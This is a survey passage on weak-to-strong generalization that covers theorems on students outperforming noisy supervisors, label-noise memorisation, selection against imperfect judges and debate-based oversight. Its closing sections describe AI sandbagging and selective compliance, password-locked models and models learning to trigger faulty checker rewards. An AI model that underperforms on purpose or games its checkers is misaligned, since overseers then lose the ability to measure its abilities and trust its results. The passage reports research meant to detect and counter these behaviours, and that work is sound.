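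Later work extends the bound to other measures of error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, prove a version for cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which penalises a model for giving the right answer low probability. They also relax the convexity assumption by letting the student average k models from a possibly non-convex class, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* adapts the argument to another standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, but still assumes convexity. Lower cross-entropy doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, since a model can reduce its loss by becoming less confident in answers that remain wrong.

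### Fitting the mistakes without learning them

A student able to copy its supervisor exactly may still outperform it when trained on a limited number of weak labels. Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predicts well on new inputs. This can happen when the model has many more features than training examples, because it can memorise each wrong label using a combination of many minor features that barely affects its other answers.

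Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study yes-or-no questions with features drawn from a normal distribution. The supervisor learns from n correctly labelled examples and then labels a much larger set for the student. The supervisor's features are a subset of the student's, so the student could copy the supervisor's rule perfectly. The student uses the smallest weights that fit all the supervisor's labels exactly. In some settings, as n grows, the supervisor's accuracy approaches 50%, no better than guessing, while the student's approaches 100%.

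For this to happen, the truth has to lie along one of the directions that the student's features emphasise most, and the supervisor's features have to emphasise it less. This is a mathematical version of the assumption that truth is salient. Small weights on strongly emphasised features have a large effect, so a preference for small weights favours the truth over the many minor directions that contain the supervisor's mistakes. Wu and Sahai divide what the student learns into the surviving signal along the true direction and contamination from everything else. If λ is the ratio of signal to contamination, the student's accuracy is

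1/2 + (1/π) arctan λ.

A ratio of 1 gives 75%, and a ratio of 10 gives about 97%. Training on more weak labels can raise the ratio, because each label contains a little information about the truth and these contributions add up in the same direction.

More labels don't always help, however. The theorem limits how many there can be, and Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate its supervisor once the weak labels greatly outnumber the features. They also expect imitation if the supervisor's mistakes lie along a direction that the student emphasises moderately, because with enough labels the student will learn that direction too. A model pretrained on human writing may well place at least moderate emphasis on what people believe. Wu and Sahai acknowledge that in practice the truth rarely lines up exactly with one of the main directions, so they expect partial improvements rather than a jump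 from guessing to near-perfection.

A small example in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows how the student can lose the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the true answer y is +1 or −1. The supervisor sees y mixed with random noise ζ, in proportions such that its best prediction is

0.6y + 0.49ζ.

The supervisor's mean squared error is 0.4, of which 0.16 comes from shrinking y to 0.6y and 0.24 from the noise. The student has clear access to y but none to ζ. It fits the supervisor's training labels almost perfectly by memorising the noise through many irrelevant features, but on new inputs it predicts close to 0.6y, so its error is about 0.16. The supervisor gets the sign of y right about 89% of the time, and the student gets it right essentially always.

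If the student could also observe ζ clearly, it could predict the supervisor's noise. It would then learn 0.6y + 0.49ζ, and its error would be 0.4, the same as the supervisor's. A more knowledgeable student is better at predicting the truth, but it may also be better at predicting its supervisor's mistakes, and the example doesn't show which effect will matter more.

These examples use students that are linear in their features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses a small neural network that learns its own features from the labels of a simpler, linear one. The inputs contain easy signals, hard signals, or both. When weak labels are scarce, the student fits them all, and whether this is benign or harmful depends on

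n × p² × (signal strength)⁴ / (noise⁴ × dimension),

where n is the number of weak labels and p is the share of inputs with both signals. The overfitting is benign if this quantity is above one constant and harmful if it is below another. Halving the share of inputs with both signals therefore requires four times as many labels to compensate. When labels are plentiful, as Oliveira and Paquette note in their survey of this work, stopping the training early improves the student.

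### Stopping before the student learns the mistakes

Early stopping can let a student outperform its supervisor even without pretraining. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the two-layer setting that Oliveira and Paquette use, in which a wide student network learns only from the labels of a narrow supervisor. Stopping early helps because the student learns what is correct in those labels before it learns most of the supervisor's mistakes.

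In this result, a student with no prior knowledge beats its supervisor through size alone, so a student's gain doesn't by itself show that it already knew the answer. This complicates the interpretation of experiments with language models, where Burns and colleagues explain the gains as knowledge elicited from pretraining.

Oliveira and Paquette calculate how large the gain can be. Suppose the inputs have D dimensions and the truth is a pure pattern of degree k, where a higher degree means more complexity. If the supervisor has D^α neurons, with α greater than k, its error is on the order of D^−(α − k), and a student that stops training at the right time has an error on the order of the square of that. With D = 100, k = 2 and 100,000 neurons, α is 2.5, so the errors are roughly 0.1 for the supervisor and 0.01 for the student, ignoring constants. With fewer than about 10,000 neurons, the supervisor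 can't learn the pattern, and the student gains nothing substantial from it. For the networks they analyse, these results assume that the random features behave like normally distributed ones, which their simulations support but don't prove. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* shows that, for a related method, the student's error can follow a better scaling law than its supervisor's, so its advantage can grow with scale.

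Medvedev and colleagues prove a similar quadratic limit on the student's improvement beyond these networks, for arbitrary features and a broad class of learning rules, including when the student's features come from pretraining. A student can therefore approach zero error only if its supervisor does, and a supervisor slightly better than chance can't produce an accurate student. On a scale where predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1, a supervisor with an error of 0.9 can produce a student with an error of about 0.81 at best.

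This limit applies to mean squared error, while Wu and Sahai count wrong answers, so it doesn't contradict their result that a student can become nearly perfect with a supervisor that is nearly guessing. If the true answers are +1 and −1 and the student always predicts one tenth of the true answer, its mean squared error is 0.81, but its prediction always has the right sign. The limit therefore restricts students that must predict quantities accurately, such as the reward for an action, more than those that only need to choose between two answers.

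### Differences between the two models' features

The supervisor may be capable enough for a task and still make mistakes because its own training data were noisy. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, analyse this case. They use the observation that fine-tuning changes a model mainly in a small number of directions, called its intrinsic dimension. Let the supervisor use d_w such directions and the student d_s, and let their overlap be d_o. The supervisor learns from n noisy labels and then produces N weak labels for the student. The part of the supervisor's error caused by noise is proportional to d_w/n, and the student's is proportional to

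d_o/n + (d_s/N) × (d_w − d_o)/n.

The student inherits the supervisor's noise in the directions the two models share. Noise in the supervisor's other directions acts like random error in the student's training labels, so it averages out over many of them. For example, suppose the supervisor uses 100 directions and trains on 1,000 noisy labels, while the student uses 20 directions, shares 10 of them with the supervisor, and trains on 10,000 weak labels. The supervisor's error is then proportional to 0.1 and the student's to about 0.0102, roughly a tenth as much. If both models use the same 100 directions, the student's error is the same as the supervisor's.

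Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a supervisor that recognises a car's brand by its design and a student that uses the logo. The supervisor's errors about designs have little to do with logos, so they act like random label noise for the student. This supports the explanation in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which attributes the gains to complementary knowledge. Dong and colleagues note that the experiments in that paper also found smaller gains for more similar models.

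The calculation assumes that the supervisor's errors come far more from noise in its training labels than from an inability to represent the task. It therefore fits superhuman work poorly, because supervisors there are likely to err because the task is beyond them. More training labels wouldn't reduce those errors, and the formula doesn't cover them.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) extends this approach to one kind of systematic error. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general. For example, a reviewer might have learned to trust changes with long comments because careful programmers used to write them. The theorem divides the errors of both supervisor and student into a part due to noisy labels and a part due to spurious correlations. The second part arises when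 some groups of inputs are more or less common in training than in testing. The student inherits more of the supervisor's reliance on spurious features when the two models represent those features more similarly. Here too, the student benefits from representing the task differently. But a model that has learned from human writing to associate long comments with careful work may represent them much as the reviewer does.

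Elicitation can have a more modest meaning. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a strong model with pretrained features for many tasks learns from a supervisor that specialises in one of them. The student becomes more broadly capable than the supervisor because it learns the target task while keeping its knowledge of the others. On the target task, however, the supervisor's errors limit the student's accuracy, and the theorem doesn't show that the student corrects them.

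### What the assumptions have in common

The main results make quite different assumptions, and none of them can be checked completely without correct labels.

| Result | What must be true of the supervisor's errors | What must be true of the student | Can developers check this without correct labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudolabel correction | Mislabelled inputs have many correctly labelled neighbours with the same true answer | It treats neighbours alike and fits most of the labels | They can check consistency and fit, but not expansion |
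| Coverage expansion | Unlabelled inputs have neighbours among both correct and wrong labels | It treats neighbours alike and fits most of the labels | They can check consistency and fit, but not expansion |
| Disagreement bound | Anything, but the student gains only from errors it can't express | Its class is convex and contains the truth | They can measure disagreement, but not whether the class contains the truth |
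| Benign overfitting | They lie mainly in directions that the student's features de-emphasise | Its features strongly emphasise the truth, and it has enough weak labels but not too many | They can measure which directions the features emphasise, but not which one is the truth |
| Random-feature networks | They come from the supervisor's limited size | It is much larger and stops training at the right time | They can compare sizes, but the right time depends on the truth |
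| Intrinsic dimension | They come mostly from noise in the supervisor's own training labels | Its features suit the task and overlap little with the supervisor's | They can measure overlap, but not whether the features suit the task |

In most of these results, the supervisor's errors are hard for the student to learn because the student can't express them, can't see what causes them, or would have to contradict correct labels nearby to copy them. The random-feature results require only that the student learns most of the errors more slowly than the truth. Developers can test these assumptions on tasks for which they have correct labels, but applying the results to superhuman tasks depends on the assumptions still holding where no one can check them.

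The positive theorems and the lower bounds are compatible because the positive theorems allow fewer possible truths. With a supervisor error of 0.20 and a disagreement of 0.07, Charikar and colleagues guarantee a student error of at most 0.13. If we drop the assumption that the truth is in the student's class, the same two numbers allow an error as high as

0.20 + 0.07 + 2√(0.20 × 0.07) ≈ 0.51.

This happens when the student moves away from the supervisor in exactly the wrong direction. Likewise, the supervisor can't be right about everything if the student can express the truth but can't reproduce the supervisor's labels. For pseudolabel correction, which inputs are mislabelled depends on the truth, so the expansion condition may hold for one truth and fail for another even if the labels stay the same.

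The positive theorems bound only average error. A student guaranteed to have at most 11% error could still approve every one of the 3% of code changes that contain a race condition. To rule that out, the theorems' assumptions would have to hold for race conditions in particular, and the reviewer's mistakes there don't meet the expansion condition.

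## When a student copies predictable errors

Two equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students. A student that learns its supervisor's predictable errors can even end up less accurate than the supervisor.

### How often the label on an input is wrong

The function η(x) gives the chance that the weak label on an input x is wrong. If a project sends each code change to a random reviewer, and 30% of its reviewers would misjudge a particular change, η is 0.3 for that change. The supervisor's error rate is the average of η(x) over all inputs.

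A flexible student that answers yes-or-no questions and has unlimited weak labels learns how often each kind of input receives each label, then gives the more likely one. It is therefore right where η(x) is below 1/2 and wrong where η(x) is above 1/2. Its error rate is the share of inputs on which η(x) exceeds 1/2, not the average of η(x). Three invented cases, each with a strong ceiling that makes no errors, show how much the supervisor's and student's error rates can differ.

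| How often the weak labels are wrong | Supervisor's error | Student's error | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% of the time on every input | 12% | 0% | 1 |
| 90% of the time on a tenth of inputs, 10% of the time on the rest | 18% | 10% | 0.44 |
| 60% of the time on a fifth of inputs, never on the rest | 12% | 20% | −0.67 |

A supervisor with a 12% error rate can thus produce either a perfect student or one that is wrong on 20% of inputs. Where the labels are wrong 60% of the time, a student that always picks the more likely label is always wrong. The supervisor is wrong more than half the time on every input that the student gets wrong, so the student's error rate stays below twice the supervisor's. A student that instead drew its answers at random, in the same proportions as the labels, would have the same error rate as the supervisor.

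Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove guarantees of this kind for limited data. They measure the signal that the labels on an input retain, which for yes-or-no questions with a definite answer is 1 − 2η(x), or zero if η(x) is above 1/2. If the signal may be zero on a share ε of inputs, no method that sees only weak labels can guarantee an error below ε/2. Training on the labels as if they were all correct guarantees an error of at most ε, plus a term that shrinks as labels accumulate. That term shrinks slowly where the signal is weak. For the same guarantee, labels that are wrong 45% of the time require 64 times as many examples as labels that are wrong 10% of the time.

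Even more of the labels can be wrong when questions have more than two possible answers, as long as the errors are spread evenly across the wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues trained a network to recognise the ten handwritten digits, and it stayed accurate until about 90% of the labels were wrong, after which its accuracy fell sharply. They also tested real human mistakes, using photographs with 40% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier, built on features that another model had learned without labels, was right on 96% of test images. This fits their estimate that the most likely label was wrong for at most 4% of the images.

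A student's low confidence reveals some of the errors it has learned. Where labels are wrong 60% of the time, they split 60 to 40, and the student is unsure. But if labels are wrong 90% of the time on some inputs and 10% of the time on the others, they are equally consistent on both groups, and the student is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

A student that gives wrong answers can still rank inputs correctly. Suppose reviewers approve 60% of faulty changes and 95% of sound ones. A student that picks the more likely label approves everything, but it gives sound changes a higher probability of approval. A few correct labels would then be enough to find a better cut-off. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that this ordering survives a broad range of input-dependent errors. The ordering is lost if reviewers approve faulty changes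 as often as sound ones.

### A supervisor that always gives the same answer

In most experiments, the weak model gives the same answer every time it sees the same input, as does the code reviewer who never notices race conditions. For such a supervisor, η(x) is either 0 or 1, so a flexible student with unlimited labels learns to imitate it. The student can do better than the supervisor only if something limits which inputs it can distinguish or how much it learns in training.

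Suppose that, of the reviewer's 10,000 changes, 300 contain only a race condition, which she misses, and another 1,700 contain faults that she notices. She approves the 300 and rejects the 1,700. A student that can tell faulty code from sound code, but doesn't separate one kind of fault from another, learns to reject all faulty changes, including those with race conditions, because only 15% of the labels on faulty changes are wrong. A student that does separate race conditions from other faults learns to approve changes that contain only a race condition, because the reviewer approved all 300 of them. The labels are the same in both cases, so whether an error is predictable depends on the student.

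Li and Cai compare two hypothetical cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 if the largest part of the supervisor's errors lies outside what the student can represent, and 6 if it lies inside. A less accurate supervisor can therefore produce a more accurate student.

Burns and colleagues tested the same idea on science questions, using a language model's internal features. Their weak supervisors were simple classifiers that saw only some of those features, while the student saw all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The student barely improved on its supervisors and agreed with them far more often than the supervisors were right. Burns and colleagues then randomly flipped correct labels until they were only as accurate as the weak supervisors' labels. Students trained on these were much more accurate than the labels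 themselves. When the researchers added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that saw 300 features, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, removing the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

An error's position in a longer answer can matter too. *Shape of Thought* (2025) cites experiments by Havrilla and Iyer in which language models tolerated many isolated slips in worked solutions, such as miscalculations, but even a few logical errors that spoiled every later step hurt their performance.

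### Whether models learn the truth before the errors

A student that can learn its supervisor's mistakes may still learn the correct answers first. The early evidence for this came from random errors. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017) found that networks able to memorise pure noise still learn simple patterns first when their data contain any. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian et al., 2020) describes an image classifier trained on data with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The classifier at first gave the right answer even for many of the mislabelled images, but it later memorised the wrong labels.

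Liu and colleagues explain why with a proof for a linear classifier trained to separate two clusters of points. At the start, the classifier fits no example well, so every example pulls on its parameters with similar force. Most labels are correct, so the combined pull is towards the truth. Once the classifier has learned the truth, it fits the correctly labelled examples and they stop pulling. The mislabelled examples then dominate, and the classifier fits them using the many directions in the data that are unrelated to the true distinction.

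Newer experiments show the same two phases in more detail. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), a network trained with 40% of its labels corrupted gave the right answer for 96% of the corrupted examples after five passes through the data. It began memorising the wrong labels after ten to twelve passes and had memorised nearly all of them by the two-hundredth. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), Du, Mondorf and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on four-digit sums, 5% of which had random wrong answers. By step 4,000, the models gave the right first digit for almost all of the mislabelled sums, although they had never seen the correct answers to those sums. They began to memorise the wrong answers only after step 5,000. Even then, one of the middle layers still held the correct first digit for about half of the mislabelled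 sums, and a later layer replaced it with the memorised one. The models remained almost perfect on new sums.

Fine-tuning a pretrained model can follow a similar course. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) summarises work by Tänzer and colleagues, who fine-tuned the language model BERT to find names in text, using noisy labels. They saw a fitting phase, then a phase in which performance settled, and finally a memorisation phase.

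This order is common but not universal. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that models learning arithmetic fitted the wrong labels before the right ones. Those models processed the whole dataset at every step, and the paper suggests that in this setup each wrong label influenced training more than each right one. Du and colleagues mention another exception, grokking, in which a model memorises its training data first and learns the general rule much later.

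A larger difficulty is that almost all this research uses random errors. A model has to memorise random errors one at a time, but it can learn a consistent mistake as a rule. If networks learn simple patterns first, they will learn the supervisor's mistakes early whenever the rule behind those mistakes is simpler than the correct one.

Burns and colleagues constructed several sets of labels, each as accurate as a weak model's but wrong on different questions. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but when the errors were a weak model's, they often improved for a time and then began to learn them. Students learned the errors much faster when the wrong labels were those on the longest questions, a rule they could pick up without understanding the content.

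### The number of labels and the length of training

Extra labels help a student average out random errors, but they also make a consistent error easier to detect. Suppose the code reviewer either slips at random on 3% of changes, or has a blind spot that makes her approve every race condition but is otherwise always right. Random slips give each wrong label a probability of 0.03 and each correct label 0.97, while the blind spot gives every label a probability of 1. After 33 labels with one mistake, the evidence favours the blind spot by about 90 to 1, and after 100 labels with three mistakes, by about 700,000 to 1. Networks don't learn by this exact calculation, but it shows how quickly more labels can outweigh a student's initial bias towards treating mistakes as random.

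Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, find that a limited supply of labels can by itself make a student better than its supervisor. In their main example, both are linear models of the same size, trained by the same rule until they stop changing. With fewer labels than dimensions, the student can't fully reproduce its supervisor. It misses much of the truth if it has too few labels and inherits the supervisor's noise if it has too many, so in some cases it outperforms the supervisor only with an intermediate number. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a similar result that Busbridge and colleagues obtained with language models in 2025. Past a certain number of labels from the weaker model, more labels drove the student's advantage towards zero, even when the student was much more capable.

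Stopping early has a similar effect if the trainer chooses the right moment. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the best moment, as judged by correct labels, raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels raised it by only about 5. The second method uses only weak labels, so the trainer can't tell whether the student is getting better at the task or at imitation.

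One might also restrict how much the student can change. According to *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim and colleagues found that adjusting only a small number of parameters generally makes fine-tuning more robust when 20% to 60% of labels are wrong, which they attribute to the model having less capacity to memorise. Burns and colleagues tried one of the same methods, low-rank adaptation, with weak models as supervisors and saw no improvement. Stronger weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to discourage memorisation, didn't help significantly either. The two results are compatible if the weak models' errors followed patterns that a student could learn with little capacity, but neither experiment tested that explanation.

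### Training that relies on the student's confidence

A different approach is to let the student's own answers compete with the weak labels. The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues introduced, which greatly improved results on many of their language tasks, trains the student towards

(1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer,

where the student's answer is rounded to 0 or 1 and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the label on a race condition is 0, for "safe", and the student leans towards 1, for "unsafe". Ordinary training pushes the student towards 0. With α at 0.75, the largest value they used, the target becomes 0.75, so the student can go on disagreeing with the label. With α at 0.5, the label and the student's answer cancel out.

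The loss protects whatever the student believes when α becomes large. Burns and colleagues raise α gradually over the first fifth of training, while the student learns mainly from the weak labels. The loss helps preserve the truth if the student has learned it by then, but reinforces the reviewer's mistake if the student has learned that she approves race conditions.

Liu and colleagues use the student's earlier outputs in a similar way, adding a term to the loss that rewards agreement with them. This keeps correctly labelled examples influential after the student has learned them and counteracts the effect of mislabelled ones, but it depends on the early outputs being mostly right. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* instead proposes training the student a second time, on the examples where it is most confident. This removes errors the student is unsure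 about, but not those it has become confident in because the labels repeat them so consistently.

### Whether greater capability helps

A more capable student can be better both at judging code and at predicting the code reviewer's labels, and these abilities can have opposite effects on whether it copies her errors. A weak student approves race conditions because it can't recognise them as faults. A more capable student recognises them and rejects them, along with the faults the reviewer notices. An even more capable student may detect that she always approves race conditions, and approve them too. Whether it does depends on how many examples it needs to detect the pattern, and a model that has already learned which bugs people tend to miss might need very few.

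So far the evidence from language models is mostly encouraging. Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students, even without early stopping and despite having more capacity to imitate. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may find it hard to reproduce the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least from limited data.

Results on random noise are less consistent. Arpit and colleagues found that larger networks handled noisy examples better in a set of handwritten digits, perhaps because they could store the noise without disturbing what they had learned about the digits. But in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, extra capacity made models memorise wrong labels faster.

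A large model may imitate human supervisors more easily than it imitates small models, because its training data consist largely of human writing. Burns and colleagues regard this as a possible major difference between their experiments and the real problem. To test the effect of very easy imitation, they added a sentence to every question that stated the weak supervisor's opinion and asked for the student's. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss it fell from around 0.8 to about 0.05, though a few tasks still showed gains. This is an extreme case, since no real supervisor's opinion will be as easy to read as a sentence in the question, but it shows that knowing the right answer does little to stop a student from copying when copying is easier.

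A more capable student carries a further risk in reinforcement learning, where it writes the answers that the supervisor judges. With random errors, training has a threshold much like the one at η = 1/2. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) locates this threshold by starting from 1 and subtracting both the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and the share of right answers it rejects. If the result is positive, errors mainly slow learning, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. When both shares equal η, the result is 1 − 2η, the same signal Zhu and colleagues use.

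But a student that writes its own answers can also shift towards the ones its supervisor misjudges. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers and concluded that the effect of an error depends mainly on whether a model can learn to trigger it. Errors that a model can trigger may stall training or make it collapse, even if they are rare at first. In one controlled experiment they describe, a checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained a particular trigger, and the model's accuracy fell almost to zero. A checker that rewarded a trigger only half the time didn't have this effect, because the model gained too little from using it.

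## Whether an adversary is the right model of supervision

The code reviewer who never notices race conditions isn't trying to deceive anyone, but her honesty only affects the labels she writes. Defenders of weak-to-strong generalization conclude from her honesty that theorems about adversaries don't apply to her, though a worst-case claim can also cover the inputs the student meets after training and what the student itself is trying to do. Her good intentions don't help if developers train another model to write code that the student will approve, or if the student recognises race conditions and deliberately approves code that contains them.

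### Errors in the labels

Worst-case analysis in computer science assumes that an opponent inspects an algorithm and picks the input on which it does worst. In *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, Roughgarden (2020) calls this the "Murphy's Law" model of data and considers it "rather paranoid and incoherent" outside security applications. The basic lower bound on weak supervision has the same structure, because for any given student, its proof constructs a set of true answers on which that student fails. Real reviewers make mistakes without looking at the student. They get tired, trust tidy code too much, or have never learned about a certain kind of bug.

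Still, an honest reviewer and a malicious one can write identical labels. Suppose a saboteur can falsify 3% of the labels on 10,000 code changes and wants the student to approve changes with race conditions. If he scattered his 300 wrong labels at random, the student would average them out. It works much better to approve the 300 changes whose only fault is a race condition and label everything else correctly. The honest reviewer, who misses race conditions, produces exactly the same labels, so a student trained on them will be the same whoever wrote them.

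The saboteur can choose the most damaging fault, whereas the reviewer's blind spot depends on the gaps in her education and might cover only something minor, such as inconsistent indentation. If she overlooked one of twenty kinds of fault at random, it would be the most damaging kind one time in twenty. So the reply that people aren't adversaries has some force, but less if people tend to miss the serious faults. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors when they check the work of more capable models.

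Assuming an adversary can also be a way to handle ignorance. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK's AI Security Institute, deals with debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The post assumes that people answer at most a share ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. It therefore proposes letting the debater who attacks a claim overwrite the human answers to any set of questions up to that share. A claim wins only if the argument for it survives every such change, so a winning argument also survives the actual errors, wherever they fall. This doesn't assume that the judge is malicious. Even if people mean well, doing without the precaution requires knowing something about where their errors fall.

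The precaution can cause many true claims to lose. A reader points out in a comment under the post that the answers relevant to one claim may be a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so the attacking debater could overwrite every one of them. If a claim depends on 50 answers out of a million and ε is 1%, the debater may overwrite 10,000. Another commenter asks how anyone could measure ε on questions without known answers. One suggestion in reply is to have larger and more expert teams spend longer on the same questions. Another is to raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it a little, but this sets ε by how much caution still allows progress rather than by how often people are wrong.

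### Inputs that optimization selects

An average-case theorem applies to a stated distribution of inputs, and optimization changes that distribution. A judge that is wrong about 1% of ordinary answers can be wrong about most of the answers chosen because the judge rated them highly.

Suppose a model writes several candidate answers to a question and a developer keeps the one that the judge rates highest. Each candidate has a 1% chance of being faulty and wrongly rated above all the sound ones. If the candidates fail independently, the chance of keeping a faulty answer from n candidates is

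1 − 0.99ⁿ.

For 100 candidates this is about 63%. The developer wants the best answer, and the judge is no less accurate than before on any single candidate. But the developer searches for the highest rating, and in this example the judge gives its highest ratings by mistake.

The result depends on how the errors are correlated. The table below compares independent errors with two other cases. In all three, each candidate, taken alone, has a 1% chance of being overrated.

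| Number of candidates | Candidates fail independently | Errors occur only on a tenth of questions, where each candidate has a 10% chance | All candidates for a question are overrated, or none are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 10% | 1% |

Correlation of this kind lowers the average failure rate because many of the overrated candidates fall on the same questions, and the developer picks only one answer per question. But on those questions failure is almost certain, and writing more candidates doesn't help. Correlation can also raise the average. If every batch of 100 contains exactly one overrated candidate, the developer picks a faulty answer every time.

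The failure rate can't exceed n times the rate for a single candidate, whatever the correlation, because the developer can only pick a faulty answer if the batch contains one. Choosing the best of 5 therefore raises a 1% risk to at most 5%, so an average-case guarantee keeps much of its value when selection is mild. If the correlation is unknown, guaranteeing a risk below 1% when choosing the best of 100 requires a rate below 0.01% for a single candidate.

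The example also assumes that a mistaken rating is always the highest. If mistakes only raised faulty answers to the same rating as sound ones, and the developer broke ties at random, the risk would stay at 1% for any number of candidates. Wrongly marking down a few sound answers hardly matters, because plenty of others remain to choose from. The judge's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the result of selection, which depends mostly on how often the judge greatly overrates an answer.

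A second judge can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first judge's. If each judge overrates 1% of candidates and the developer uses the lower of the two ratings, both judges will overrate the same candidate only 0.01% of the time. The risk of picking an overrated candidate from 100 then falls from 63% to about 1%. If the two judges share a blind spot, the risk stays at 63%. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared blind spots to be common in automated alignment research, because AI agents share weights, training data and training methods, while the people reviewing them share human biases. They add that even when each piece of research is correct, people can be misled if they combine the results as though the uncertainties were independent.

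Training on a judge's ratings changes which answers the model writes, not just which finished answer is chosen. Suppose a model's drafts contain 90 faults per thousand that reviewers notice and 10 that they don't. If training removes nine tenths of the noticeable faults and none of the others, 9 noticeable faults and 10 unnoticed ones remain. The total falls from 100 faults per thousand to 19, but the share that reviewers miss rises from 10% to 53%. Bowkis and colleagues describe this effect in research by AI agents, and it can happen even if no agent is sabotaging the work.

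AI systems may also make mistakes that human reviewers have never had to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a research agent that puts a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name that could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer's record on human work is weak evidence of how well she would catch this kind of mistake.

The post on systematic human errors draws a similar distinction for debate. People may be wrong on only a small share of the questions they normally receive, but trained debaters may steer them towards strange questions that they almost always get wrong. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, even if they can't say what distribution of questions would be normal, so they can focus their most careful human checking on those questions. That gives a more relevant error rate, provided that people can judge the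 questions at all.

### Students that hold back

The theorems so far treat the student as a rule that training fits to labels. A sufficiently capable student might instead know the right answer and choose not to give it. This is called sandbagging, which *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs* (Roger, 2025) describes as an AI strategically performing worse than it could if it tried as hard as possible. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2025) found that language models can do this on evaluations, which makes capability evaluations less trustworthy. A model could also comply selectively, doing good work where its overseer can check the result and poor work elsewhere.

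The argument from salience doesn't solve this problem, because a student may represent the truth well and still withhold it. The problem also remains if the supervisor makes only honest mistakes, because it is the student that withholds the truth.

Deliberate underperformance could also distort the measurements. Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student 70%. The strong model could reach 90%, but it underperforms even when developers train it on correct labels, so they measure a ceiling of 72%. The PGR appears to be 10/12, or 0.83, but the student has recovered only a third of the real gap.

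But training changes a model without needing its cooperation, so it may remove the underperformance. Researchers have tested this on models they trained to hide an ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct early test of weak labels. The models in the study imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, so the researchers could measure the hidden ability with the password and then try to recover it without one.

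A few high-quality demonstrations often restored most of the hidden ability in programming and mathematics, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. When Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from a weaker model that was often wrong, the students became better than that model but often remained far below their full ability, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. They think weak-to-strong generalization probably explains the gain. As a check, they trained the students on answers from the weak model that the students were already imitating. This should have taught them nothing, but it slightly improved their accuracy on two of the four tasks.

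Reinforcement learning often recovered most of the models' ability when people could recognise correct answers but not produce them. It worked poorly when the models' visible performance was so bad that they almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which hid abilities, and another team tried to identify which ones. Training on one correct demonstration of a task restored full performance in every model that was holding back. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement after training didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Even with training allowed, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly.

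Both studies also found that the choice of training task matters. Taylor and colleagues couldn't restore performance by training the models on tasks where they weren't holding back. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations from one subject often restored hidden ability in others if the model had also been hiding its ability in the first subject, but had little effect if it already performed normally there. This is a problem for a plan to train superhuman models on easy tasks and rely on generalization to hard ones. A model that complies selectively would already do well on the easy tasks, so training on them might leave its behaviour on the hard tasks unchanged.

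One advantage of weak labels is that people can provide them even for the hard tasks, and more recent evidence suggests that they can be useful there. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), training on a weaker model's answers was the most effective of the methods tried on models that withheld information from a weaker overseer.

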